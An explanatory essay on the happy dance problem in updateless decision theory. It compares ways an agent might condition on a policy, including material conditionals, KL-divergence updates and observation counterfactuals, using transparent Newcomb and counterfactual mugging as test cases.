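# The Happy Dance Problem: How an Updateless Agent Should Evaluate a Policy

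## The problem and the kind of agent that faces it

The happy dance problem comes from decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given what it believes and wants. Abram Demski posted it online in November 2017 as *The Happy Dance Problem* and credited the ideas mainly to another researcher, Scott Garrabrant. The problem concerns agents that decide how to respond to an observation without first using it to revise their beliefs. If such an agent reasons in one natural-looking way, it concludes that it should do an embarrassing dance whenever it receives money, because refusing to dance looks like evidence that no money will come.

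In Demski's story an agent has some chance of getting a pile of money. If the money comes, the agent can do a happy dance or keep still, and it would rather keep still, since dancing is embarrassing. If no money comes, there is nothing to decide. Demski writes M for "you get a pile of money" and H for "you do a happy dance", and gives the agent these figures:

| Outcome | Probability | Utility |
|---|---|---|
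| No money (not M) | 0.5 | $0 |
| Money, no dance (M and not H) | 0.1 | $1,000 |
| Money and a dance (M and H) | 0.4 | $900 |

The probabilities are the agent's prior, which it holds before it learns whether the money has come. The prior gives a 50% chance that the money comes and, if it does, an 80% chance (0.4/0.5) that the agent dances. Nothing in the story explains the 80%. Nobody pays the agent to dance or makes the money depend on dancing, so the agent just happens to believe this about itself. Almost anyone would say that it should keep still, since dancing is as bad for it as losing $100 and gains it nothing.

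### Acts as news

The reasoning that goes wrong here descends from evidential decision theory (EDT), the rule of choosing the act whose performance would be the best news. To score an act *a*, an EDT agent supposes that it has learned that it does *a*, and works out how well it would then expect things to go:

V(*a*) = Σ P(*w* | *a*) × U(*w*)

Here *w* is a way the world might be, U(*w*) is its utility, and P(*w* | *a*) is its probability conditional on the act *a*. Richard Jeffrey, who set out the theory in the 1960s, saw no effective difference between preferring something as an act and preferring it as a news item, "for you make the news" (quoted in Gallow's *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*).

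In most of life this is harmless, because the acts that would be good news are the ones that do some good. But an act can be good news without doing any good. In *Causal decision theory* (1981), David Lewis complained that the evidential rule commends "an irrational policy of managing the news". He meant choosing an act because it is evidence of something good that the act does nothing to bring about. Lewis and other causal decision theorists score an act only by what it causes.

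Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, give an example with a blackmailer. An artificial agent that trades on the stock market thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who can predict the agent perfectly, finds out whether the scandal is real. The researcher then sends a message demanding $100 million in exactly two cases: there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and the agent will refuse. The message explains all this. An EDT agent reasons that if it pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million, but if it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. So it pays. Yet the scandal has already either happened or not, so paying gives the agent evidence that there is no scandal but does nothing to prevent one.

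It would be easy to suppose that the happy dance is one more case of this sort. It isn't, at least for an ordinary EDT agent. Such an agent updates: once it has made an observation, it replaces its earlier probabilities with probabilities conditional on what it has observed. When it sees the pile of money, the probability of "no money" falls to zero. It then compares two conditional expectations:

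- if it dances, having seen the money: $900
- if it keeps still, having seen the money: $1,000

The agent keeps still. It can already see the money, so neither dancing nor keeping still gives it evidence about whether the money comes. The 0.4 and the 0.1 therefore no longer affect the comparison, and the answer would be the same if the agent had been 99% sure that it would dance.

### Why an agent might decline to update

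The dance causes trouble only for an agent that does not update on what it sees. The standard reason for wanting such an agent, strange as that sounds, is a thought experiment from Vladimir Nesov's 2009 post *Counterfactual Mugging*. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) retells it with smaller sums. Omega, which can predict the agent perfectly, tosses a fair coin. On heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. On tails, Omega works out what the agent would have done on heads, and gives it $100 if it would have paid and nothing otherwise. The agent knows all of this.

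Suppose the coin lands heads. An agent that updates now gives no weight to tails. Handing over $10 is a pure loss, so it refuses, whether it follows EDT or the causal theory. Before the toss, the same agent would have seen things differently. Being disposed to pay was worth

0.5 × (−$10) + 0.5 × $100 = $45

and being disposed to refuse was worth nothing. The agent would have been glad to bind itself to pay, and when the moment comes it does the opposite.

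An agent that can rewrite its own code has a reason to remove this kind of conflict in advance. *UDT1.01*, a 2024 post that opens a series on the subject, argues that work on an AI's way of deciding is wasted if the AI will predictably replace it as soon as it can. Soares and Fallenstein add that picking responses in advance is more flexible, because the agent can always pick the ones that updating would have produced, whereas an agent that updates cannot always act as it would have chosen to in advance.

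Their own blackmail case supports this. Before any message arrives, a trader that will pay has a 99.6% chance of getting the demand, which comes whenever there is no scandal, and an expected loss of about $100.2 million. A trader that will refuse loses $150 million in the 0.4% of cases with a scandal and nothing otherwise, so its expected loss is $0.6 million. Here, judging by the prior *stops* the trader from managing the news.

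Not everyone finds the mugging persuasive. The coin has already landed, the agent will never receive the $100, and Nesov concedes that paying looks absurd from the agent's position. Readers of Nesov's post also invented an opposite predictor, "No-mega", which rewards only those who would have refused Omega. If No-mega's reward is also $100, then paying Omega is the better disposition only if the chance of meeting No-mega instead of Omega is below 9/29, or about 31%. This example shows a drawback of never updating more than it refutes paying. An agent that never updates always relies on its prior, so a peculiar belief in that prior remains even after the evidence comes in. The agent in the happy dance problem has such a belief about its own dancing.

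### The updateless rule, in two versions

Wei Dai proposed the best-known theory of this kind, later called updateless decision theory (UDT), in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). The agent still uses its observation to tell which situation it has to respond to, but not to discard the other possibilities.

Demski and colleagues write Dai's first version, UDT 1.0, in a form close to this:

π\*(*o*) = the action *a* that maximises E[ *u* | π\*(*o*) = *a* ]

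Here π\* is the agent's policy, a rule that assigns an action to each observation the agent might make, so π\*(*o*) is its response to the observation *o*. Utility is *u*, and E is the expectation under the prior. In words, an agent that observes *o* takes the action with the highest expected utility, calculated with its original probabilities and conditional on that action being its response to *o*.

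UDT 1.0 can fail when an agent's responses to different observations have to fit together. Demski and colleagues illustrate this with two buttons. The agent presses red or green, loses its memory of the choice, is told that this is now the second time, and chooses again. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing for a mixture. UDT 1.0 chooses each response separately, based on its beliefs about the other. If the agent thinks the other press will be red with a probability above two thirds, red has the higher expected payoff, so the agent can end up with $5 instead of $10.

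Dai had assumed that the best overall policy would somehow fall out of choosing each response well. After finding an apparent counterexample, Dai published a corrected version, UDT 1.1, in February 2010:

π\* = the policy π that maximises E[ *u* | π\* = π ]

The agent now compares whole policies by its prior, picks the best, and does whatever that policy prescribes for the observation it actually makes.

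UDT 1.1's correction makes no difference to the happy dance. Only one observation, the arrival of the money, calls for a choice, so there are just two policies, "dance on seeing the money" and "keep still on seeing the money". Choosing a response to the money is therefore the same as choosing a whole policy, and the two formulas compare the same two options. Whatever goes wrong with the dance cannot be the failure to coordinate responses that UDT 1.1 repaired.

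Both formulas keep one part of EDT, the upright bar, which means "conditional on". The agent still asks how good things are likely to be *given* that it responds in a certain way. Because it doesn't update, it treats whether the money comes as an open question, and its response can again be evidence about the answer. Judging by the prior stopped the agent from managing the news in the blackmail case, but it can bring that behavior back in the happy dance.

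### The transparent boxes

A second, very similar problem is a reason for caution about blocking the dance with a blunt rule, such as never letting a response count as evidence about the observation that prompts it. In that problem, most supporters of updateless reasoning want the opposite answer.

It is a variant of Newcomb's problem. In the original, an agent faces a clear box holding $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take both or only the opaque one. A reliable predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. In the transparent version, the agent can see into both boxes before it chooses. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) states that the formerly opaque box holds the $1,000,000 if and only if the predictor believes that the agent would take only that box upon seeing both boxes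 full.

The predictor's rule depends on what the agent would do "upon seeing both boxes full", not on what it ends up doing. For some agents, the predictor could not consistently follow a rule based on the actual choice. For example, an agent might take both boxes when the large one is full and only the large one when it is empty. If the predictor had to fill the large box exactly when the agent would end up taking it alone, it would break the rule whether it filled the box or left it empty. Basing the rule on the response to two full boxes avoids this problem. It also means that this response affects whether the large box is filled even if the agent never sees both boxes full.

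An agent that updates does badly because, when it sees that both boxes are full, it compares $1,001,000 for taking both with $1,000,000 for taking only the large one, and takes both. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares point out in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) that evidential and causal agents both do this, so the predictor leaves the large box empty and they get only $1,000. An agent that would leave the small box finds the large one full. If the predictor makes no mistakes, the policy of leaving the small box is worth $1,000,000 when judged in advance, and the policy of taking both is worth $1,000.

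Demski directly compares the box problem to the dance problem. In both, the agent sees its good fortune and can then accept a small loss for no apparent gain, by leaving $1,000 behind or by dancing. In the agent's prior, that response is correlated with the good fortune. The predictor's inspection of the agent explains the correlation in the box problem, but nothing explains it in the dance problem.

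*Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein 2024) gives a reason to think that leaving the small box is not just a way of managing the news. Writing about the original Newcomb problem, Isaacs and Levinstein agree with Lewis that EDT mismanages the news, but deny that its recommendation to take one box proves this, because other theories recommend the same choice on quite different grounds. Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares defend, recommends it because the predictor's choice depends on what the agent's decision procedure would output. The money does not depend in this way on whether the agent dances. A good updateless theory ought therefore to recommend both leaving the $1,000 and not dancing, and it needs some way to distinguish the two situations.

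### How the problem arose

Researchers arrived at this puzzle while trying to work out how an agent could be updateless about logic as well as about coins and boxes. They had been working on this since the invention of logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. They thought UDT already handled the easier case, ordinary uncertainty about the world. There it seemed to be a simple and complete answer to the conflict between what an agent would choose beforehand and what it chooses at the time, and they hoped to extend it to logic.

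At a research retreat in the summer of 2017, they realised that UDT was hard to define even in the easy half. On 17 August, after conversations with Demski and several others, Garrabrant (2017) wrote up a possible repair in *Conditioning on Conditionals*. Demski did not find it especially satisfying, and on 17 November he posted the happy dance problem to illustrate the difficulty more clearly.

The difficulty is in what the agent conditions on. An agent that has seen the money conditions on "the money came and I danced", which is one row of Demski's table. An updateless agent has to condition on "I dance if the money comes" while leaving open whether it comes. Garrabrant observes that this is not a standard event, and no row of the table corresponds to it. One could add the policy to the problem as another variable and write down how likely everything is under each policy, but Demski calls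 that "just cheating", since filling in those numbers requires already knowing the answer to the question at issue. Demski suspects that this trick is what hid the gap for so long. The open problem is to define what it means to condition on a policy using only the three probabilities in the table.

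## Conditioning on a policy with ordinary probabilities

The obvious way to give "I dance if the money comes" a probability is to read it as a material conditional, the "if" of elementary logic. This reads "if M then H" as "not M, or H". It is false only when the money comes and the agent keeps still, so it is true whenever no money comes. It is an ordinary event made up of rows in Demski's table, unlike a policy. The agent can therefore condition on it in the usual way, by removing the row where it is false and scaling up the probabilities of the others until they add to one.

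### Striking out a row

To suppose that it will dance, the agent strikes out "money, no dance", which had probability 0.1. The other rows add up to 0.9:

- no money: 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.556
- money and a dance: 0.4/0.9 ≈ 0.444

The policy of dancing is then worth 0.4/0.9 × $900 = $400.

To suppose that it will keep still, the agent strikes out "money and a dance", which had probability 0.4. The other rows add up to 0.6:

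- no money: 0.5/0.6 ≈ 0.833
- money, no dance: 0.1/0.6 ≈ 0.167

The policy of keeping still is worth 0.1/0.6 × $1,000 = $166.67, so the agent dances. In *The Happy Dance Problem*, Demski presents this calculation as the naive approach and rejects its answer.

The error is in how the calculation treats the worlds without money. All of them comply with both policies, because an agent that gets no money never breaks a rule about what to do with it. Striking out violations therefore removes only money worlds, so conditioning on either policy makes the money look less likely than the 50% it started with. The effect is larger for the policy the agent thought less likely. Because the agent expected to dance, conditioning on keeping still removes 0.4 of probability, while conditioning on dancing removes 0.1. Another sign of the error is that the two material conditionals have probabilities of 0.9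 and 0.6, which add up to 1.5, although the agent must have exactly one of the two policies. The extra 0.5 comes from counting the no-money worlds twice.

The recommendation depends on how likely the agent thinks it is to dance. If the chance of money stays at 50% and *p* is the probability that the agent dances if the money comes, then dancing is worth 900*p*/(1 + *p*) dollars and keeping still is worth 1,000(1 − *p*)/(2 − *p*) dollars. At *p* = 0.5, these values are $300 and $333, so the agent keeps still. It dances once *p* exceeds about 0.54.

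Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) give a rule with this structure in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*. They study agents that alternate between acting and observing, and one of their versions of EDT conditions on the agent's whole future policy by conditioning on the set of all histories consistent with it. A history in which some observation never occurs is consistent with every response to that observation, so the rule in effect uses the material conditional.

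Everitt and colleagues ask whether such an agent could make rain less likely by resolving to do something highly improbable if it rains. They answer no, because they also require policies to be time consistent, meaning that each planned action must still be the best one when the time comes to take it. If it does rain, the improbable action will usually not be the best. The same requirement would prevent the happy dance, but an updateless agent can't adopt it, because the agent would then have to refuse to pay Omega in the counterfactual mugging.

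A time-consistent agent can still draw odd inferences from its hypothetical responses. In another of their examples, a parasite makes its hosts fond of cats. The agent can pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it, and may later meet a kitten. An agent that conditions on its whole policy takes the fact that it would not pet a kitten as evidence that it is healthy, so it skips the doctor, whereas an agent that conditions only on its next action sees the doctor.

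### Setting the conditional probability

Garrabrant's *Conditioning on Conditionals* instead represents a policy by the probabilistic conditional P(H | M), the probability of dancing given the money. The agent changes this probability from its prior value of 0.8 to one to suppose that it will dance, or to zero to suppose that it will keep still. This doesn't determine the other probabilities, most importantly the probability of the money. Garrabrant proposes changing the prior as little as possible, which requires a measure of how far apart two distributions are.

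The measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(*i*) log( P(*i*) / Q(*i*) )

For each possible outcome *i*, the logarithm compares its probability under P with its probability under Q, and the sum averages these comparisons using P's probabilities. The result is zero if P and Q agree everywhere and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric, so D(P‖Q) and D(Q‖P) usually differ. It is infinite if any outcome has zero probability under Q but positive probability under P.

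Let P be the prior and Q the distribution the agent adopts when it supposes a policy. Q has to give zero probability to the outcome that breaks the policy, so D(P‖Q) is infinite for every candidate and there is nothing to minimise. Garrabrant's way round this is to approach the zero gradually and take a limit, and the result depends on how one approaches it. That makes three definitions:

1. Minimise D(Q‖P), holding the probability of the action given the observation at one.
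2. Minimise D(P‖Q), holding that conditional probability at *x*, and let *x* rise to one.
3. Minimise D(P‖Q), holding the probability of the forbidden outcome (the observation followed by some other action) at *x*, and let *x* fall to zero.

All three definitions agree with ordinary conditioning when we condition on an ordinary event. Garrabrant gives an example where they differ, with two possible observations and two possible actions, and probability 1/4 for each of the four combinations. Suppose that the agent takes the first action given the first observation. Definitions 1 and 3 remove the combination of the first observation and the second action and give the other three 1/3 each, so the probability of the first observation falls from 1/2 to 1/3. Definition 2 instead moves the removed combination's 1/4 to the first observation with the first action, which then has probability 1/2, so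 the probability of the first observation stays at 1/2. Garrabrant prefers this result because the choice of an action should not change the probability of the observation that prompts it.

One can see where the difference comes from by splitting the divergence in two. For the dance,

D(P‖Q) = (divergence over whether the money comes) + P(M) × (divergence over the response to it)

In D(P‖Q), the second term is constant, because Definition 2 fixes the response and the term's weight, P(M), is 0.5 from the prior. The first term is smallest, at zero, when the money keeps its prior probability. In D(Q‖P), the second term's weight is Q(M), which can vary. Making the money less likely then reduces the penalty for an unexpected response, and the more unexpected the response, the further the money's probability falls. The minimum is at 0.444 for dancing and 0.167 for keeping still, exactly as with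 the material conditional. Definition 3 gives the same figures because it fixes only the probability of the forbidden outcome, so the probability taken from that outcome spreads over all the others in proportion to their prior probabilities.

| Definition | First observation in the small example | Value of dancing | Value of keeping still |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 (same as the material conditional) | 1/3 | $400 | $166.67 |
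| 2 (the probabilistic conditional) | 1/2 | $450 | $500 |

With definition 2, the agent has a 50% chance of getting the money under either policy. Dancing is worth 0.5 × $900 = $450, and keeping still is worth 0.5 × $1,000 = $500. The agent therefore keeps still, and its belief that it would probably dance does not affect the choice.

### How philosophers update on an "if"

In a closely related debate, philosophers have long disagreed about how people should change their beliefs when a reliable source tells them "if A, then B". The standard test case is Bas van Fraassen's Judy Benjamin problem, which *Probability Update* (Grove and Halpern, 2013) discusses at length. A soldier is lost in an area that is half Red and half Blue territory. Each half contains a Headquarters area and a Second Company area, and she thinks she is equally likely to be in any of the four. Her own headquarters radios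 that, if she is in Red territory, the odds are 3 to 1 that she is in the Headquarters area. Most people think she should still give Red territory a 50% chance. Minimising D(Q‖P) lowers that chance to about 47%, and it would lower it for any odds other than even.

Van Fraassen nevertheless rejected the popular answer, because it makes the probability of Red jump when the message becomes certain. Suppose the message is that if she is in Red territory, she is definitely in the Headquarters area. That rules out one quarter of the map, so ordinary conditioning lowers the probability of Red from 1/2 to 1/3, as in Garrabrant's small example. The popular answer keeps it at 1/2 for any odds short of certainty.

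Grove and Halpern defend the popular answer by enlarging the set of possibilities. They treat the message as a fact about what headquarters believes, and give Judy a prior over the beliefs headquarters might have. With a uniform prior, headquarters' opinion about whether she is in Red or Blue is independent of its opinion about where in Red she would be. The probability of Red then stays at 1/2 whatever the odds in the message, even if they amount to certainty. They concede that enlarging the set in other ways could lead to other answers.

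In *Learning From Conditionals* (2019), Eva, Hartmann and Rafiee Rad look for a single rule that needs no enlargement. They recommend minimising the "inverse" Kullback-Leibler divergence between the new distribution and the old one, Σ P log(P/Q). This is D(P‖Q), the same direction as in Garrabrant's definition 2. They prove that this rule leaves the probability of A unchanged whenever the source gives B a probability below one. Douven and Romeijn had reached an equivalent update in *A new resolution of the Judy Benjamin problem* (2011), but did not endorse it for every case.

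Eva and colleagues also justify the choice better than Garrabrant, who mostly relies on the custom of varying the second distribution. They want a rule that agrees with the standard method when the evidence concerns a plain proposition, and that minimises expected inaccuracy under some scoring system in which people always expect their own probabilities to score best. Among the divergences they consider, only this one gives such a rule.

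However, they disagree with Garrabrant about the case where B is certain given A. They argue that the person has then learned that "A and not B" is false, and should condition on the material conditional. This makes A less likely, which they find reasonable because the news has eliminated some of the ways A could be true. Garrabrant takes the limit instead, so A keeps its probability.

This difference determines what the agent does in the happy dance, because a policy involves certainty. If an agent evaluated its policies with the rule from Eva and colleagues, being 99.9% likely to dance would be worth about $450, and being 0.1% likely to dance about $500. At exactly 100% and 0%, the values would drop to $400 and $167, and the agent would switch to dancing. Eva and colleagues propose the rule for learning from a trustworthy speaker, not for choosing policies. A speaker usually has some reason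 for asserting an "if", and a listener can learn from that reason too. An agent that merely supposes a policy has no speaker to learn from.

Eva and colleagues use this point to defend the material conditional against an awkward case. Sarah learns from her sister that if it rains tomorrow, the two of them cannot have drinks at their hotel. Conditioning on the material conditional alone makes rain less likely, which seems absurd. Eva and colleagues reply that Sarah also learns that something, such as a wedding party, will prevent the sisters from drinking indoors. When they add this as a third proposition, independent of the weather, the probability of rain does not change. This repair works, but like Grove and Halpern's, it needs a fact missing from the original probabilities.

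For an "if" short of certainty, their final strategy also requires that learning "if A, then probably B" make A more likely if B already seemed likely, and less likely if B seemed unlikely. Günther and Trpin (2022), in *Bayesians Still Don't Learn from Conditionals*, reply with a counterexample. Bob knows that his friend Laura regularly performs a rain dance. He then hears that if it is sunny tomorrow, she will do one. Since Bob already expected her to dance, the strategy makes him more confident of sunshine. Similarly, someone who doubts that a match will be cancelled would have to consider rain less likely on hearing "if it rains, the match will be cancelled".

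Günther and Trpin conclude that some conditionals carry evidence about A itself, while others only describe what A would cause. They also see no reason why certainty should need a separate rule. The first point matters more here, because it means the right update depends on why A and B go together.

The dispute is still open. Eva and colleagues support conditioning at certainty partly with a "Dutch book" argument, according to which people who update in any other way will accept a series of bets that is sure to lose. McNamara and Zhang (2024) argue in *Dutch Books, Indicative Conditionals, and Rational Updating* that this reasoning relies on a hidden assumption and supports conditioning only in special cases. *Learning conditionals* (2024), by contrast, defends ordinary conditioning against a proposed new rule for "if" statements.

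### The same numbers for the boxes

Garrabrant's definition 2 gives the right answer to the happy dance, but the transparent boxes show that the problem is not solved. Let M now stand for "the large box is full" and H for "the agent leaves the small box behind". The large box holds $900 when full, and the small box holds $100. To keep the payoffs the same as before, suppose that an agent whose large box is empty gets nothing.

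The probabilities can match as well. Say the agent thinks there is a 40% chance that it is disposed to leave the small box, and that the predictor always fills the large box for agents with this disposition. It also fills the box by mistake for one in six of the agents that would take both. Then:

- full box, and the agent leaves the small one: 0.4, worth $900
- full box, and the agent takes both: 0.6 × 1/6 = 0.1, worth $1,000
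- empty box: 0.5, worth $0

This is Demski's table with new labels. But in this story, being disposed to leave the small box is worth $900, and being disposed to take both is worth $1,000/6, or about $167.

Any rule that takes only the three probabilities and the three payoffs as input must treat the two problems alike. An agent that follows such a rule either keeps still on seeing the money and takes both boxes, or dances and leaves the small box. An agent using the material conditional dances and leaves the small box. An agent using definition 2 keeps still and takes both boxes, because the definition holds the chance of a full box at 50% whatever the agent would do, and so values leaving the small box at $450 and taking both at $500. Demski wants the agent to keep still in one problem and leave the small box in the other. No refinement of the formula can achieve that because, as Demski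 writes, there "isn't enough information in the probability distribution" to tell the two problems apart. Someone who thinks it right to take both boxes could accept definition 2 as it stands, but everyone else needs to give the agent more information than the table contains.

One candidate is a causal diagram, which a reader suggested in the comments on Demski's post. The diagram would have an arrow from the money to the agent, and each policy would change how the agent responds. Demski replied that in this case the proposal amounts to definition 2, so the agent takes both boxes. The reader answered that if the predictor is known to simulate the agent, the policy should control the prediction as well. Demski agreed that this could work if the agent has some way to identify which parts of the diagram it controls, a step they both described as "magical".

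Garrabrant had already suggested much the same repair in *Conditioning on Conditionals*. The transparent box problem contains two instances of the agent, the real one and the predictor's simulation. The agent could apply definition 2 to both at once, setting each instance's probability of leaving the small box to 1. Neither instance would then change the probability of its own observation, but the simulated one would change what the real one is likely to see. If the predictor simulates the agent perfectly, leaving the small box becomes worth $900 and taking both becomes worth nothing. The happy dance involves no second instance, so the probability of the money stays at 50% and the agent keeps still.

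Both answers are the ones Demski wants, but Garrabrant found the repair unsatisfying because the agent has to know in advance where all its copies are. That could be hard even if the predictor runs the agent's program. A predictor that reasons about the program without running it may contain nothing the agent could identify as a copy.

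## Treating the policy as a fact about the agent's code

*The Happy Dance Problem* proposes a different repair, also credited to Garrabrant, in which the agent has beliefs about what its own code would do. Demski calls claims of this kind "observation counterfactuals" and writes them as "M □→ H", which means that the agent's code would output "dance" if its input were the arrival of the money.

A program has a definite output for an input even if it never receives that input. So M □→ H can be true or false in a world where no money comes, whereas the material conditional is always true there.

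Demski adds the rule that if M □→ H and M are both true, then H is true. So if an agent's code would make it dance on seeing the money, and it does see the money, it dances. Without this rule, an agent could suppose that it has the dancing policy and yet expect not to dance when it sees the money. The rule doesn't limit what the agent believes about its code in worlds without money.

As Demski notes, these counterfactuals are unusual because they concern which action the agent would take after an observation it doesn't make. Decision theorists usually ask what would follow from an action the agent doesn't take.

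### Splitting the worlds without money

In worlds where the agent gets the money, the rule determines whether its code would make it dance. It would dance in worlds with a total probability of 0.4 and keep still in worlds with a total probability of 0.1. The worlds without money make up the other 0.5. Demski gives no figures for dividing them between the two kinds of code, so the two priors below are only an illustration.

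| | Money (both priors) | No money, independent prior | No money, predictor prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code would dance | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Code would keep still | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

With the independent prior, the agent is 80% likely to have dancing code whether or not the money comes. To suppose that it would keep still, it strikes out the whole top row. That removes 0.4 from the money worlds and 0.4 from the others, so the chance of money stays at 50%. Supposing that it would dance removes 0.1 from each side, with the same result. The two policies are worth:

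- dancing: 0.4/0.8 × $900 = $450
- keeping still: 0.1/0.2 × $1,000 = $500

With the predictor prior, the same steps give:

- dancing: 0.4/0.5 × $900 = $720
- keeping still: 0.1/0.5 × $1,000 = $200

The predictor prior would suit an agent facing the transparent boxes, with "dance" meaning "leave the small box". Such an agent thinks that its code is equally likely to leave the small box or take both, and that the predictor is right 80% of the time. The agent keeps still in the Happy Dance Problem and leaves the small box in the transparent boxes problem, as Demski wants. Yet someone who recorded only how often the money came and how often the agent danced would get the same figures from both priors.

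A small departure from independence would change the first answer. Let *x* be the probability that no money comes and the code would have danced. Dancing is then worth 360/(0.4 + *x*) dollars and keeping still is worth 100/(0.6 − *x*) dollars, so the agent keeps still only if *x* is above about 0.383. Under independence, *x* is 0.4, just above that threshold. Because the dance costs little compared with the money, the agent will dance if it believes that dancers get the money 52% of the time and others 45% of the time.

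The same formulas show that the material conditional goes wrong because no single prior gives both of its values. The $400 for dancing is correct if all the worlds without money contain dancing code (*x* = 0.5), and the $166.67 for keeping still is correct if none of them do (*x* = 0).

Demski's reservation about this solution is that the agent gets the right answers only if it already believes that its code is correlated with the full box and not with the pile of money. Demski can't say where such beliefs come from. That leaves observation counterfactuals "still almost as mysterious" as a list of how likely everything is under each policy, an approach the same post dismisses as cheating. In a later comment, Demski adds that assuming a policy with known probabilistic relationships to everything else doesn't explain where the counterfactual information comes from.

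One response is that there may be no uniquely correct source. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* defends a "subjectivist" view by analogy with probability theory. The laws of probability require, for instance, that the probabilities of A and not-A add up to one, but they leave much of what to believe open. Rational beliefs about counterfactuals might likewise have to satisfy only a few coherence constraints. Demski's rule looks like one of these, but an agent could satisfy it and still dance, because the rule allows the agent to apply the predictor prior to the pile of money.

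### What kind of fact a policy is

Wei Dai, who proposed UDT, asked in a comment on *The Happy Dance Problem* why the new notation was needed. Dai would have written the dancing policy as S('M') = 'H', where S is the agent's program, 'M' is its input string, and 'H' is its output string. Dai had conjectured that an agent could condition on this statement about its program like any other logical statement, once there was a good theory of uncertainty about logic.

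Dai's version suggests that the predictor's result should be logically correlated with S's output because part of the predictor's computation analyses S. Nothing in the happy dance problem analyses S before the money arrives. Dai called this explanation a guess about what a correct theory would imply, and asked whether logical induction confirmed it.

If Dai is right, the happy dance problem is partly about logical uncertainty, because the agent needs probabilities for logical statements to decide whether to dance. It also has to stay uncertain about its own program, because once it has worked out what S outputs on 'M', the other policy has probability zero and ordinary conditioning on it is undefined.

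The reader who proposed a causal diagram had a different doubt, that observation counterfactuals might duplicate causal reasoning. Demski answered that a causal diagram still leaves open how to suppose a strategy, which is a function from what the agent knows to what it does. Causal decision theorists suppose an action by setting a variable to one value, but a strategy can produce different actions in different worlds. Demski offered observation counterfactuals as a less "magical" way to suppose a strategy, and the reader agreed that they were what a causal agent should mean by one.

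*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) includes the agent's policy as a variable in the causal graph. Each ordinary variable has a second variable attached, called its mechanism, which determines how it responds to the variables that feed into it. The mechanism of a decision is the agent's policy, or decision rule. In the paper's graph of the transparent boxes, one arrow runs from the prediction to the decision, because the agent can see whether the box is full. Another runs from the agent's policy to the mechanism of the prediction.

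An updateless agent compares decision rules and ignores what it has seen. It can do this evidentially, by conditioning on a rule, or causally, by intervening to set the rule. Either way it leaves the small box behind. MacDermott and colleagues stress that the agent must both choose a rule and ignore what it has seen, since choosing a rule while still conditioning on the full box doesn't have the desired effect. They don't discuss the happy dance, but its graph would have an arrow from the money to the dance and none from the decision rule to the money, so neither kind of updateless agent would dance.

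The missing arrow carries the same information as the split of the 0.5, so whoever draws the graph must already know it. MacDermott and colleagues suggest how an agent might learn it. For the causal version, one could assign decision rules at random to other agents and record what happens to them. The evidential version needs only a record of how rules and outcomes correlate. Even that record is hard to collect here, because an agent that never gets the money never shows what it would have done with it. To find out, someone would have to read the agent's code or run it on a false input.

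The two versions can also disagree. Suppose there is no predictor, but one manufacturer tends both to give its robots money and to program them to dance, which produces the same figures as the predictor prior. A robot that conditions on its rule values dancing at $720 and keeping still at $200, so it dances. A robot that intervenes on its rule leaves the chance of money at 50% either way, so it keeps still.

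MacDermott and colleagues think the evidential version is probably an adequate substitute for functional decision theory. The two seem to diverge only on problems that philosophers doubt are well defined, such as the smoking lesion, in which a single cause produces both cancer and a tendency to smoke. The manufacturer case has the same structure. Observation counterfactuals therefore stop the agent from dancing when its code and the money are independent, but they don't stop an evidential agent from choosing a policy merely because that choice would be good news.

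### Updating on the money first

An agent that updates doesn't need this machinery. It keeps still in one problem and takes both boxes in the other. Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, argues in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) that taking both boxes is correct. If he's right, an agent doesn't need to tell the two problems apart, because in both it should take the larger sum in front of it.

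The usual argument for leaving the small box is that agents who do so end up richer. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, MacDermott and colleagues calculate that an agent disposed to take both boxes can expect $11,000, and one disposed to leave the small box can expect $990,010. Schwarz replies that this depends on what one compares. If two agents both face a full box, or both face an empty one, the agent that takes both boxes gets $1,000 more. The agent that leaves the small box comes out ahead only if the comparison includes how often each of them finds the box full.

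Schwarz accepts that an engineer designing an agent for a whole lifetime should count this. But the best design would depend on the environment, since someone might decide to punish agents that follow functional decision theory. Schwarz also thinks an engineer can often get the benefits by changing what the agent wants. An agent with enough pride would rather expose a blackmailer than pay, so it deters blackmail without a new decision theory.

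In Schwarz's blackmail example, someone can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once. Functional decision theory recommends refusing, because people who would refuse are less likely to receive such threats. Schwarz calls this "insane", because it is too late to avoid the threat, but admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

Another of Schwarz's cases closely resembles the happy dance. A man is deciding whether to have children and knows that having them would make him miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, and he values existing even miserably. So the theory recommends that he have children. His existence corresponds to the money and his misery to the dance, but here his father's reasoning really links the two, much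 as the predictor does in the box problem. People who would leave the small box must either accept this recommendation or explain how the father differs from the predictor.

Taking both boxes has a drawback too. MacDermott and colleagues point out that evidential and causal agents would both commit in advance to leaving the small box if they could. Schwarz's position is therefore better suited to an agent that can't bind or rewrite itself than to one that can.

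Schwarz also questions functional decision theory because it requires an agent to suppose that a mathematical function gives an output it does not give. Anything follows from a mathematical falsehood. Schwarz asks why the agent couldn't instead suppose that it is the kind of agent who chooses a certain option in the problem. Some possible agents do choose that option, so this supposition isn't contradictory.

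### Whether a different policy means different code

Jessica Taylor's *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* (2020) addresses the same difficulty. A robot learns that its source code is A and takes action X. Later it runs A on everything it had observed and finds that A outputs X. If the robot now imagines having taken action Y, it seems to be imagining that a fixed computation has a different result. Taylor describes two ways to avoid this.

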